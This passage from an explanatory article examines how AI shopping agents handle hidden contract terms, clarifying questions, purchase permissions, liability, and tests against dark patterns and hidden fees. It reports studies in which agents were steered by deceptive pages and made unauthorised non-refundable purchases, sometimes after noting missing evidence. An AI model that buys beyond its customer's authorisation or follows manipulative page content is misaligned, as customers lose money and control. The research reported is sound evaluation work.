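| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HK$439 | always chose the cheapest room | HK$11,609 |
| GPT-4o | HK$712 | HK$370 | HK$1,073 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HK$1,616 | HK$414 | HK$3,604 |

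With no information about the user, every model paid far more for flexibility than the guests did, so an unaided agent might well overpay to avoid a lock-in. When a short description presented the user as a budget-minded student, Gemini made the opposite mistake. It took the cheapest room every time and ignored the refund, even though a refund can save a student money if plans change. "Find me the cheapest" may have a similar effect, although the researchers didn't test those words. The business traveller's HK$11,609 is more than three times the price of the most expensive room on offer.

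The guests' figures come from one hotel in one city, and Reusens and colleagues treat them as a point of comparison, not as the correct answer. The large swings in the models' valuations are more worrying than the gaps between models and people. Given three past choices of the more expensive room, Gemini would pay ten times as much for access to the hotel's club. Shortening the club's description roughly halved the value all three models placed on it, which gives sellers an obvious way to influence them.

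This still seems to happen with newer and larger models. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. Hints that the purchase was a treat or an upgrade, instead of a routine replacement, more than doubled the share of premium choices on average. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised that share by 36%. Using a larger model or step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce these effects.

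Ordinary software is therefore a safer way to price contract terms than the language model. The agent can store the customer's own figures, say £15 for an hour on hold and £50 to avoid a year's commitment, and the software can add them to each offer's total cost. The customer can then read and correct the figures, which they can't do if the model values the terms internally.

### When a question is worth asking

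Suppose a customer has a 30% chance of moving house, which would trigger a £150 exit fee on the cheapest offer. A rival offer costs £25 more and has no exit fee. If the agent doesn't ask about the move, the rival is the better choice, because the expected exit fee on the cheapest offer is 0.3 × £150 = £45, which is more than the £25 difference in price.

If the agent does ask, it can pick the rival for a customer who is moving and the cheapest offer for one who isn't. The expected extra cost is then 0.3 × £25 = £7.50. The question is worth £25 − £7.50 = £17.50, and the agent should ask it if the customer would accept the time and annoyance of answering to save that much.

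Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that follows this rule. For each question it could ask, the agent estimates how likely each answer is and works out the best choice after each one. It then calculates how much better the average result would be than the best choice it could make now, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the largest remaining gain, or none if no gain is positive. In tests that included flight booking and online shopping, the agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

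The value of the question about moving depends on how uncertain the agent is:

| Chance of moving | Expected extra cost without asking | Expected extra cost after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £7.50 | £1.25 | £6.25 |
| 1 in 6 | £25.00 | £4.17 | £20.83 |
| 30% | £25.00 | £7.50 | £17.50 |
| 60% | £25.00 | £15.00 | £10.00 |
| 90% | £25.00 | £22.50 | £2.50 |

The value of asking the customer peaks at one in six, where the two offers are equally good and the agent would otherwise have to choose at random. A question that can't change the agent's choice has no value, even if the agent knows little about the answer.

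This arithmetic assumes that customers know whether they will move. Many can only say "possibly" or "probably not". If "possibly" means a 60% chance and "probably not" means 10%, an overall chance of 30% implies that 40% of customers will say "possibly". The agent would pick the rival offer for those customers, at £25, and the cheapest offer for the rest, at an expected cost of £15. The average cost is £19, so asking the question now saves an average of only £6.

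The burden of asking is harder to measure, and it varies by question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) caps the number of questions an agent may ask and also penalizes it for each one, adding more to the penalty the less useful the question is. On a scale where the most useful question scores 10, a question that scores 8 adds 0.2 to the penalty and one that scores 2 adds 0.8. A shopping agent limited to, say, three questions should ask about facts that affect several contracts. A planned move matters for broadband, energy and gym contracts, so the agent should ask about it once and save the answer.

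An agent has less need to ask questions when the customer can easily undo a purchase. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes the possibility of correction in its calculation. If the cheapest offer allows free cancellation for 14 days, the agent could buy it, tell the customer about the exit fee, and let them switch to the rival. If we value the trouble of switching at £5, the expected extra cost is 0.3 × £30 = £9. That is only £1.50 more than if the agent had asked first, so asking isn't worthwhile if the question is even slightly annoying.

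But this relies on the customer reading the message. If only half of the customers who move act on it in time, the expected cost rises to £27, which is worse than buying the rival.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on household planning tasks, where it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models also did worse than the new method, and they generally asked fewer questions when the researchers let them reason for longer. A developer therefore can't count on longer reasoning to make a model ask when it should.

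### Permission to buy

An agent can identify what its customer would like without having permission to buy it. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) studied this difference using 270 cases about clothes and hotel rooms. They started with products that suited the shopper, good information, a normal price and the right to return the clothes or cancel the room. They then changed these conditions, mostly one at a time. Fifteen people each imagined being the shopper and judged whether the agent should refuse to buy, ask first or buy automatically.

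Even when every condition was favourable, 37 of 63 judgements were against allowing an automatic purchase. Sixteen AI models were then given the same kinds of case, with standing instructions that ranged from buying only if certain to just buying the best match.

Purchases that the customer couldn't undo are the closest thing in the study to a lock-in, and models were far more likely to make them without asking under the loosest instruction than under the strictest. The rate rose from 8% to 83% for final-sale clothes and from 19% to 90% for non-refundable hotel rooms. Models also bought when the product information didn't settle the shopper's main concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough. In 60% of those purchases, the model had flagged the evidence as missing or contradictory.

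An explicit price limit worked much better. Under the looser instructions, models bought over 90% of the time whether the price was 12% or 90% of the limit, but almost never when it was 20% over. This suggests customers should set limits on more than the payment. A mandate could limit the total to £450 over the year, the exit fee to £50 and the term to 12 months, and ordinary software could enforce all three.

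Shimizu and colleagues also tried using a second, cheaper model to check, before each purchase, whether the product information answered the shopper's concern. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the shopper to confirm. This stopped every purchase based on weak evidence. Under the loosest instruction, it required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agent had asked every time. However, the researchers had planted the gaps that the second model was checking for, and they didn't test it on real shops' pages.

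People disagreed a lot about what an agent may do without asking, but each person was fairly consistent. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's judgements typically predicted 79% of that person's other judgements. But for the one person who judged every case, a model trained on either clothes or hotels was right over 80% of the time in that domain and only about 31% of the time in the other. An agent that has learned when its customer wants to approve a pair of shoes should therefore learn that customer's preferences for insurance separately.

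Giving each agent a written summary of the person's rules reduced unauthorised purchases for all sixteen models. GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 74% to 20%. But rates with the summary still ranged from 11% to 48%, which is one reason to enforce the most important limits in software.

The study had only fifteen human participants. They were playing a role, two had co-written the paper, and none of the cases involved a long contract. People might be more cautious about an 18-month commitment than about a jumper, or they might be glad to leave the whole decision to an agent.

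### What a confirmation must show

A confirmation that says only "Buy for £22 a month?" leaves the customer to approve a headline price. It needs the total cost, the worst plausible cost, the way out and whatever the agent failed to check. Here is what that might look like for the £150 exit fee, with an invented total of £400 and an 18-month contract:

| Item | What the customer sees |
|---|---|
| Total cost | £400 over 12 months, which is £25 less than the best offer with no exit fee |
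| Worst plausible cost | £550, if you move house at the end of the year |
| How to leave | Free for the first 14 days, then £150 until month 18. By phone only, with 30 days' notice |
| Not checked | Two providers' websites blocked the agent, and the list of late-payment fees didn't load |

The comparison in the top row matters because a total alone doesn't show what the customer gets in return for the exit fee. To estimate the worst plausible cost, the agent could include any event with at least a one-in-twenty chance of happening, plus any rarer loss the household couldn't afford, such as a Griddy bill after a winter storm.

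The customer's approval should cover only the terms shown on the screen, so the agent has to ask again if the price or the exit fee changes before checkout. It should ask for confirmation only when a purchase needs it, because customers who have to confirm every tube of toothpaste will soon approve every request without reading it.

The CMA takes a similar view of when to confirm. *Agentic AI and consumers* ends with a case study of a personal agent that negotiates offers, switches suppliers and buys things within limits its user sets. The risks it lists include bad switching decisions that don't reflect the customer's preferences. Its safeguards include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and an alert before any decision that is irreversible or has a large impact. The case study doesn't define high risk, but for most households a contract with a £150 exit fee would seem to qualify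 and a rolling monthly contract would not.

The CMA's companion guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), uses the example of a service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and finds the cheapest matching deals. Under the guidance, the service should prominently disclose how much of the market it looked at, what data it searched and any limitations in the results. This supports including a "not checked" line. The service should also fix the agent quickly if it keeps returning deals that don't match what the customer asked for.

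### Who bears the loss

Suppose a customer tells an agent never to accept an exit fee, but the agent misses one and the customer later owes £150. The customer may have to pay the seller and then try to recover the money from the agent's operator.

In Britain, the CMA says businesses answer for their AI agents as they do for their employees, which supports the claim against the operator. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The case study also lists as a safeguard clear liability for an agent that acts outside its instructions. But the guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, and neither CMA document says whether the seller's contract binds the customer.

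The customer is probably bound by the contract if the seller disclosed the fee properly and had no way of knowing about the customer's instruction. As discussed earlier, it is unsettled whether showing the fee to the agent counts as proper disclosure. A customer who notices the mistake during a cooling-off period can cancel instead of arguing the point.

Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to make contracts without a person reviewing them. A deal that an agent negotiates binds its user as if they had negotiated it themselves.

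The Act has an exception for some errors. The customer may be able to reverse a transaction if the shop fails to follow a security procedure they had agreed on, such as a spending limit or a check before large orders. This wouldn't help much with an exit fee, because few customers have such an agreement with a broadband company, and a limit on the purchase price wouldn't catch a fee due a year later.

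The customer's claim against the operator depends partly on how the agent works. According to Consumer Reports, an organisation that runs an agent under its own identity and acts as the customer's representative could be responsible for what the agent does, and may owe the customer a duty of reasonable care. If the agent logs in with the customer's password, it may be unclear whether the customer, the operator or the shop is responsible. Consumer Reports is considering building its own agents, so it has also thought about this from the operator's side.

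In either country, the customer would need to show what they had authorised. An operator can defend itself fairly well if the only instruction was "find me the cheapest" and the agent bought the offer with the lowest price. Its defence would be much weaker if its own records contained the rule "no exit fees" but no confirmation that mentioned the £150.

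## Testing whether an agent falls for hidden terms

The test needs sets of offers in which the one with the lowest headline price isn't the cheapest overall, and the tester has to know in advance which offer is best. A developer can't learn much from a few good purchases by an agent, because the offer with the lowest headline price is sometimes also the cheapest overall.

### Pairs of offers with a known answer

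In a trap pair, the offer with the lower headline price has the higher total cost. Offers A and B, the broadband deals from the opening section, form a trap pair for a customer who stays for 18 months. A has a headline price of £22 a month and a total cost of £623, while B's are £29 and £522. An agent that picks A, the trap, costs its customer an extra £101.

Each trap pair needs a control pair, in which the offer with the lower headline price also costs less in total. The tester can make one by changing a single number. If A's price stays at £22 instead of rising to £38, A costs £431, which is £91 less than B. Without controls, an agent that always chose the higher headline price would get a perfect score. The control version of A keeps its £35 set-up fee and £60 exit fee, so it also exposes an agent that rejects good offers because they include fees.

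*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test and uses nine simulated marketplaces. In every task, exactly one product met all the customer's requirements and was best on every stated preference. Agents attempted each task in a plain shop and in one that used sponsored listings, late-disclosed charges and six other ways to steer customers. The products, prices and right answer were the same in both shops, so only the presentation could explain a consistent drop in the score. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) pairs clean and misleading charts in the same way.

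Li and colleagues also invented all the product and seller names so that a model couldn't rely on training data about real ones. A broadband test should do the same, and should list the offer with the hidden terms first in half of the runs.

### Where the term appears and what the customer asks for

The tester can then move the term that makes A expensive from one place to another.

| Where the price rise appears | What a good agent does |
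|---|---|
| Beside the headline price | Picks B |
| At the checkout | Goes far enough to see it, then goes back and picks B |
| Only in the full contract | Opens the contract and picks B |
| Nowhere | Says that it couldn't find the price after month six |

In the last case, picking A isn't necessarily a mistake, so the score should depend on whether the agent reports the gap.

The test should also vary the kind of term, because an agent that accounts for set-up fees may still ignore exit fees, usage credits or insurance deductibles. Calculating the cost of some of these terms requires extra facts, such as a year of electricity readings.

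Changing the instruction tests how the agent interprets a request. If it picks the trap when asked for the "cheapest" offer but not when asked for the "cheapest over two years", it can calculate the total cost but doesn't do so unless asked. Word order can also matter. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a product that was best on two preferences, it nearly always bought the one that, of those it had looked at, did best on the preference mentioned first.

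"Best for me" has no right answer until the agent knows something about the customer. *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, uses a simulated customer who reveals certain preferences, such as wanting at least 3.5 stars, only if the agent's question contains a word like "rating" or "reviews". In a broadband test, the customer could reveal a planned move only if the agent asks about moving or how long they will stay. A list of keywords will miss some good questions, so somebody should read a sample of the questions that got no useful answer.

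The choice of language model to play the simulated customer can also distort results. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an experiment on retail tasks in which agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on this choice. Every agent in a comparison should therefore face the same simulated customer.

### Scores and sample sizes

The most obvious score is the trap rate, the share of trap pairs in which the agent picks the trap. The tester should report separately how often the agent chooses neither offer, because an agent that crashes before checkout also avoids the trap.

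The trap rate doesn't show how much money customers lose. An agent that falls for one trap in ten and loses £10 each time costs its customers an average of £1 per purchase. One that falls for one in twenty but loses £300 each time costs them £15. The second score is therefore the average loss, measured against the best offer available.

The third measure is how often the agent asks a relevant question or warns the customer. Warnings only help if they are selective. If an agent warns about 90% of trap pairs and 85% of control pairs, its warnings give the customer almost no information about which pairs contain a trap.

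To distinguish trap rates p and q, a tester needs roughly

runs per condition = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

Small tests can easily miss a problem. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between trap rates of 10% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 430 runs per condition. Telling 10% from 8% takes about 3,200. In one set of plain-shop tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in all 60 runs, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5%.

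The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs on the same pair tend to have the same result. If the tester runs each pair 20 times and the correlation between those runs is 0.1, the number of runs needed rises from 430 to about 1,250. It is better to write many pairs and run each a few times.

With four places for the term, five kinds of term and three instructions, the trap pairs come in 60 combinations. Testing each one 430 times would take 25,800 runs, plus the controls. Testing each one 30 times would take only 1,800. That gives 450 runs for each place, enough to compare the checkout with the contract overall. But 30 runs are too few to show how the agent handles a single combination, such as exit fees in the contract when the customer asks for the "best for me".

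### Finding the cause in the logs

The tester should save every page the agent received, every action it took and any reasoning it wrote. For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that records clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and a video of the screen. A program then checks the record against fixed conditions, such as whether the order includes a warranty the user didn't request.

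If A's £38 price appears on none of the saved pages, the term was unseen. If the price appears but the agent compares only £22 with £29, the term was uncounted. If the agent works out the totals of £623 and £522 and still buys A, it may have misvalued something, perhaps by deciding that the customer cares more about low bills in the first six months.

The logs Li and colleagues reviewed contain many terms that the agent didn't count. In 23 failed runs, the agent found the best product and then rejected it after misreading, forgetting or misjudging a fact. Most often, it confused the list price with the price the buyer would pay. These failures came from 19 combinations of model, task and shop. In 13 of those, the same model got the task right on another attempt, so many of the errors were lapses that a second check might have caught.

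The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than the saved pages, because a fee can appear in it without affecting the choice. The tester can confirm a diagnosis by repeating the run and supplying the missing terms or totals, as described in the opening section.

### What experiments with deceptive pages have found

Most existing experiments study dark patterns, which are page designs that trick or pressure people into choices they didn't intend. Some of these patterns have little to do with hidden terms, such as a button that shames people for declining a newsletter. Others closely resemble hidden terms, such as a fee that appears late in the purchase or an optional extra that the shop has already ticked.

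*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 600 tasks with generated web pages and 100 with saved copies of real ones. On the generated pages, the dark patterns worked on agents in 60% to 79% of runs, compared with 31% for people. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed almost every task, so the tasks themselves weren't too hard.

People lost most of their advantage over agents on "sneaking", the category that includes hidden fees and items added without asking. 55% of people and between 50% and 86% of agents fell for it.

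Ersoy and colleagues built four websites with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. When one pattern was on, the six agents they tested fell for it 41% of the time on average, and the agents that were best at completing tasks were the most vulnerable. Telling the agent, step by step, how to avoid a particular pattern worked best, but it reduced the rate by only about 32%.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) added dark patterns to 55 live consumer websites, then compared five agents with 29 people who thought they were in an ordinary shopping study. People avoided 67.5% of the patterns and the agents 62% to 68%, with no statistically detectable difference between them. In the tasks with hidden information, an extra fee appeared only after a click on a line such as "See extra fee of the product". Few agents or people clicked. Any click counted as success, even if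 the agent read the fee and then ignored it, so this part measures only whether the fee was seen.

People did about equally well in the two comparisons, but agents did far worse in *DECEPTICON*. This may be partly because Cuvin and colleagues made their generated dark patterns harder based on an agent's attempts at them. That can't be the only reason, because agents also fell for 55% to 71% of the patterns on the copies of real pages. The studies used different mixes of patterns and mostly different agent software, so neither supports a general claim that agents are worse than people. The people in *SusBench* were also young, well educated and used to shopping online.

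Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested whether agents would accept a checkout total that was 20% too high. After a general warning that websites might not be trustworthy, all five agents accepted the wrong total every time they reached the checkout. Even when told to check that the total equalled the items plus shipping and tax, minus discounts, and to stop if it didn't, the agents accepted it in 75% to 100% of cases.

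The same instructions worked much better against unwanted items in the basket, reducing failures from 100% to between 11% and 27%. An agent that checks the basket can see an extra item, but it has to do a calculation to spot a wrong total. When the researchers made the error in the total larger, GPT-5.1 missed it less often. Ordinary software that adds up the charges would catch an error of any size.

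Shi and colleagues also show why completing the task is a poor measure of success. An agent that paid the inflated total still bought the right product, so the usual scoring counted the purchase as a success.

The table gives the results that come closest to hidden terms.

| Test | What the shop did | People caught | Agents caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues | Added fees or items without asking | 55% | 50–86% |
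| Guo and colleagues | Put a fee behind a link | 82% | 85–92% |
| Guo and colleagues | Selected an extra in advance | 56% | 63–87% |
| Shi and colleagues, with explicit rules | Inflated the total by 20% | not tested | 75–100% |
| Li and colleagues | Showed the full price only on the product page | not tested | 17% and 58% |

The first four rows describe models from 2024 and 2025, so their rates are mainly of historical interest. The human figures should stay relevant for longer, and they are a reason not to rely on the customer to check the shop's final page.

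### Whether abler models resist better

The last row of the table gives results for GPT-5.6 models from July 2026. When Li and colleagues delayed only the full price, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to buy the best product in 17% of runs, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra failed in 58%. In each of its failed runs, Terra bought the product whose full price the search results left out.

Combining all eight ways of steering did far more damage. Across five model families, purchases of the best product fell from 78.6% in the plain shops to 17.3% in the steered ones. In the steered general store, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product. Newer models did much better. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 bought it in 12% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 52%. At high effort, Sol bought it in 90%.

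Cuvin and colleagues had found the opposite in older models. Dark patterns worked in 38% of runs with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5-VL and 74% with the 72-billion-parameter version. They also worked more often when Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to reason for longer. In one such run, the model closed a pop-up promoting "Air Fryer B", but its later reasoning referred back to the pop-up as a possible sign of quality, and it bought that air fryer. When allowed less reasoning, it had dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chosen a different air fryer.

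The two studies count different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The largest Qwen model also completed 39% of its tasks despite the dark patterns, and the smallest completed 12%. At least half of the smallest model's runs ended with neither the right result nor the one the dark pattern promoted, which suggests that the model often broke down before the dark pattern could influence it. Li and colleagues count only correct purchases, and on that measure larger models did better in both studies. Newer models probably resist steering better, but the older finding is a good reason to count breakdowns separately.

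In a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90% of runs when the shop was plain, but even this model found it in none of the 50 runs when the shop was steered. In each of those 50 runs, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. Comparison sites for energy and insurance also have long lists, so a test with only two offers will miss this problem. A tester can add dozens of other offers and put the best one far down the list.

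Li and colleagues tried to fix these failures by changing the agent. Before browsing, it had to write down what the customer asked for in a record that stayed fixed. Before buying, it could call a checking tool to confirm that it had searched enough and that no missing fact could change the choice. In the general store, these changes raised how often Terra made the best purchase from 12% to 67%. Putting much the same advice in its instructions raised the rate to only 30%, although the agent took almost as long. In the 88-page shop, the full system raised Sol's rate from zero to 80%. These gains come from small samples, but the checking tool is close to what an agent needs for contracts, since it can check whether an unknown exit fee could change the ranking.

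### Ranking position and sellers' wording

An agent's choice can also depend on where an offer appears and how the seller describes it. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, an inferior product appeared in its usual place in half of the runs and in a sponsored slot near the top in the other half. In its usual place, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The slot therefore changed how agents judged a product that most of them would have seen anyway.

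*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found a weaker effect of position. Agents searched more listings than people do, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a listing less than it does for people. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page. Position affected their final choices mostly at low reasoning effort. These results are compatible with Sol's failures, because an agent can search more than a person and still stop far too early on an 88-page list. A tester should place the trap at the top, middle and bottom, and test the reasoning setting that customers will get.

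ABxLab, a tool from the MIT Media Lab, runs this kind of experiment by altering existing web pages. Display order, ratings, prices and persuasive messages all strongly affected what 17 agents chose in more than 80,000 trials. The researchers describe the agents' rules of thumb as simple and brittle.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much a sentence in a product description affects a model's choice. They showed a model two nearly identical products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller.

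| Sentence added to one pair of headphones | Extra price GPT-4o accepted |
|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with the extra sentence in all three cases, so a test at equal prices alone would have shown little difference between the sentences. GPT-4o also accepted a 22% higher price for a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" over one that "1 out of 10 buyers returns", although the two statements mean the same thing. Other models reacted differently. Claude Sonnet accepted only a 1.6% higher price for the expert recommendation and avoided products that were running out.

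The study also shows why the order of offers has to vary. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product listed about 97% of the time. If each product is listed first in half of the runs, that model's choices split evenly between the products and look like indifference.

These were simple choices between two products, mostly made by older models, and the results varied considerably between pairs of products. But the method would adapt well to hidden terms. A tester could raise A's hidden charges in steps and record when the agent switches to B. Over 18 months, B's headline price adds up to £126 more than A's, so an agent that counts every charge should switch when A's hidden charges reach £126. An agent that switches at £252 treats each hidden pound as worth 50p, and one that never switches ignores the charges.

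### What happens after the checkout

Nearly all of these tests end when the agent buys something or puts it in the basket. Li and colleagues say their tasks don't include difficult cancellations or returns. An agent could do well in all of these tests and still let a £20 contract rise to £45 without noticing.

A tester can cover some of this with a simulated calendar. The agent buys the introductory offer, then the tester moves the date forward a month at a time and delivers bills, emails and new offers. The price rises in month 12. The score is the number of months the customer overpays. For the offer in the earlier example, each of those months costs the customer an extra £17. The test should also include an expired login or a broken cancellation page.

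The existing tests also provide little evidence about misvalued terms. Li and colleagues deliberately avoided trade-offs by making one product best on everything the customer mentioned. That makes the scoring reliable, but real customers often have to choose between a lower price and the freedom to leave.

It is still uncertain whether simulated shops predict how agents behave in real ones. In *DECEPTICON*, agents' failure rates on generated pages were within about eight percentage points of those on saved copies of real pages, and the same agents did best and worst on both. This agreement is encouraging, but part of it may be luck, because sneaking made up 45% of the real examples and only 15% of the generated ones. The dark patterns in *SusBench* were realistic enough that 25 of the 29 participants believed they came from the websites themselves.

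A simulated shop can make agents look better or worse than they are. Li and colleagues describe their eight combined methods as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents fail in real shops. But they left out false claims, such as fake reviews, which agents encounter in real shops. Simulated shops also admit every agent under test, while some real shops block agents altogether.

### Auditing a deployed agent from customers' bills

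The most direct evidence would be what customers paid. A year after a group of purchases, an auditor could take a random sample of the agent's customers and, with their permission, compare their bills with the agent's predictions. None of the experiments above made this comparison.

Suppose the agent predicted £348 for the year and the customer paid £431. The £83 difference might consist of a £35 set-up fee the agent never recorded, two late-payment charges of £12 each, and a price rise of £4 a month that the seller announced halfway through the year. Missing the set-up fee was clearly the agent's error. The agent might have predicted the late payments from the customer's history. The price rise may have been impossible to foresee, unless the contract allowed it.

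An agent that predicted the cost badly may still have made a good choice, so the auditor also has to work out what the rejected offers would have cost with the same usage and the same late payments. If the cheapest of them would have come to £415, the customer lost only £16 by following the agent. The auditor can do this only if the agent saved the terms of the rejected offers, because most sellers will have changed their pages by then.

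An audit can easily miss customers who have left, and they are the ones who paid exit fees. If 100 out of 1,000 customers left early and paid £60 each, the average exit cost was £6 per customer. If only half of those 100 send in their bills, while everyone else does, the audit will find an average of about £3.20. The auditor should therefore ask customers for permission to collect their bills when they buy, and collect the final bill from anyone who leaves.

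Comparing the agent's customers with people who shop for themselves could also mislead, because people who use a shopping agent may already be more careful with money. An operator could make a fairer comparison by randomly assigning customers to two versions of the agent, perhaps one that checks exit fees and one that doesn't. If annual costs typically vary by £100 around the average, detecting a £20 difference takes about 390 customers in each group. The operator would need to tell customers about the experiment and shouldn't give anyone a version it already knows is worse.

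The operator will probably have replaced the model by the time the bills arrive, but the audit is still useful if the operator ran the simulated test on the old version and kept the results. If the version with the higher trap rate also left customers with larger losses, the operator has some reason to trust the test when evaluating the next model.

The auditor can also use bills to help check whether payments from sellers influence the agent. Among offers with similar hidden costs, they can compare customers' average losses at sellers that pay the operator with those at sellers that don't. If losses are consistently larger at the sellers that pay, the auditor should examine how the agent ranks those sellers.

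## How sellers respond when agents see the full cost

Sellers design their terms around what customers compare. If many customers start using agents that compare total cost, some hidden terms will stop making money, and sellers will change their offers. They might simplify their prices, but they might also invent a charge that agents don't count yet, or try to block agents.

### Why hidden charges might stop paying

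In *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) makes the hopeful case that AI agents could stop sellers from profiting from hidden terms. Sellers can profit from late fees and awkward cancellation because people have little time to read contracts or energy to cancel them. Page cites a study of 48,154 visitors to 90 software companies, in which only 0.1% to 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least one second. An agent can read every licence, and it won't delay cancelling to avoid a long phone call. If customers respond to the full cost through their agents, a seller gains nothing by moving £10 from the headline price to a fee.

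A randomised online experiment supports part of this argument. The researchers gave 1,608 people $15 to spend on real gift cards, and varied how much of the price appeared at the start and how much only at the end. Some buyers also had an automated assistant that pointed out an identical card at a lower price and linked to it. Revealing fees late raised the average price people paid by up to about 10%, with a maximum of 13%. The assistant made overpayment 63% less common, which was enough to make showing the full price at the start more profitable for the seller than revealing fees late.

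Assistants can make a late fee less profitable than an open price, as an invented example shows. Suppose a seller makes £1 on each of 100 sales at an open price, or £2 on each sale with a late fee. Without assistants, 70 customers pay the fee, so the seller earns £140 instead of £100. If assistants send 63% of those 70 to a cheaper rival, about 26 remain and the seller earns £52.

The researchers set the prices themselves, so the experiment shows which strategy would be profitable but not whether real sellers would adopt it. Gift cards are also unusually easy to compare. Another result suggests that shopping sites may not welcome such assistants. People who were shown fees late in the purchase trusted the platform less, even though an independent seller had set the fees, and the assistant lowered their trust somewhat further. A platform could respond by banning either late-disclosed fees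 or the assistant.

### Who pays when only some customers have agents

The gift card assistant sent buyers to a rival, so the seller lost sales because of its late fee. Customers can avoid many other hidden charges and still buy from the same seller, for example by cancelling an extra that the website selected in advance. An agent that does this gets its customer the low headline price and leaves the seller to recover the lost fee from somebody else.

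Suppose every customer used to pay a $10 fee, agents now avoid it for their customers, and competition keeps the seller's profit the same. The headline price then has to rise by

fee × share of customers with agents.

| Share of customers with agents | Rise in headline price | Saving for a customer with an agent | Extra cost for a customer without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 | $9 | $1 |
| 50% | $5 | $5 | $5 |
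| 90% | $9 | $1 | $9 |

Early users of agents gain the most. As more people use agents, the gain shrinks and the burden on everyone else grows. People without agents may well be older or poorer than those who have them, which would make this a regressive transfer.

Agents may not eliminate hidden fees. In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, hotels keep charges hidden when more than half of guests are unaware of them, because avoiding $20 of extras takes $10 worth of effort. If an agent cuts that effort to $1 worth, the threshold falls from half of guests to 5%. Hotels could then keep hiding extras even if 90% of guests had agents, because fees from the other 10% would be enough to fund a low room price.

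### A simulated car-rental market

In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) cite the gift card experiment as evidence that assistants help their users, then ask what happens when sellers react. They simulate a car-rental market in which language models play 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers.

Each seller starts with a daily rate of about $70, although a rental costs $80 to supply, and makes up the difference with two charges. One is a refuelling charge of up to $15, which only the renter can avoid, by driving to a petrol station. The other is a bundle of extras costing up to $12, which the website preselects and an assistant can cancel online before a deadline. Comparing the two charges shows which savings come from delegating a task to software.

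Half the renters receive an assistant. One version only summarises the terms, recommends a plan and sets reminders. The other can also cancel the extras once the renter approves its plan. A tenth of the renters never get an assistant, so that the researchers can see what happens to people left out.

Huang and Xiao first measured how the renters behaved without an assistant. These renters read the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled the extras in time on only 36% of rentals. That figure rose to 93% with an assistant that advised them and 97% with one that acted for them. Renters with an acting assistant refuelled slightly less often, on 67% of the days when it mattered instead of 72%. About one in six unassisted renters failed to book a car and had to spend $120 on taxis, while none of those with an assistant did.

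The researchers then ran each market for eight periods without assistants, saved its state, and continued it in several copies for another 24 periods. Only some copies had assistants. In some, the sellers' terms stayed frozen, while in others the sellers could change their rates and fees, move the fees to a less visible place, or make cancelling harder. All copies used the same renters and random events, so differences between them came mostly from the assistants and the sellers' response.

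Across thirty markets, acting assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers could not adapt and $8.70 when they could. Of the $8.70, about $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 from renters who would otherwise have taken taxis. Sellers raised the daily rate and lowered both fees, recovering roughly 55% of their lost fee revenue, with a margin of error of 31 percentage points.

A simpler model, with fixed rules in place of the language models, had predicted a much harsher response.

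| Dollars per renter per day, after sellers adapt | Prediction from fixed rules | Result with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for renters with assistants | 5.60 | 8.70 |
| Rise in the daily rate | 9.60 | 4.40 |
| Extra cost for renters without assistants | 3.60 | 0.38 |

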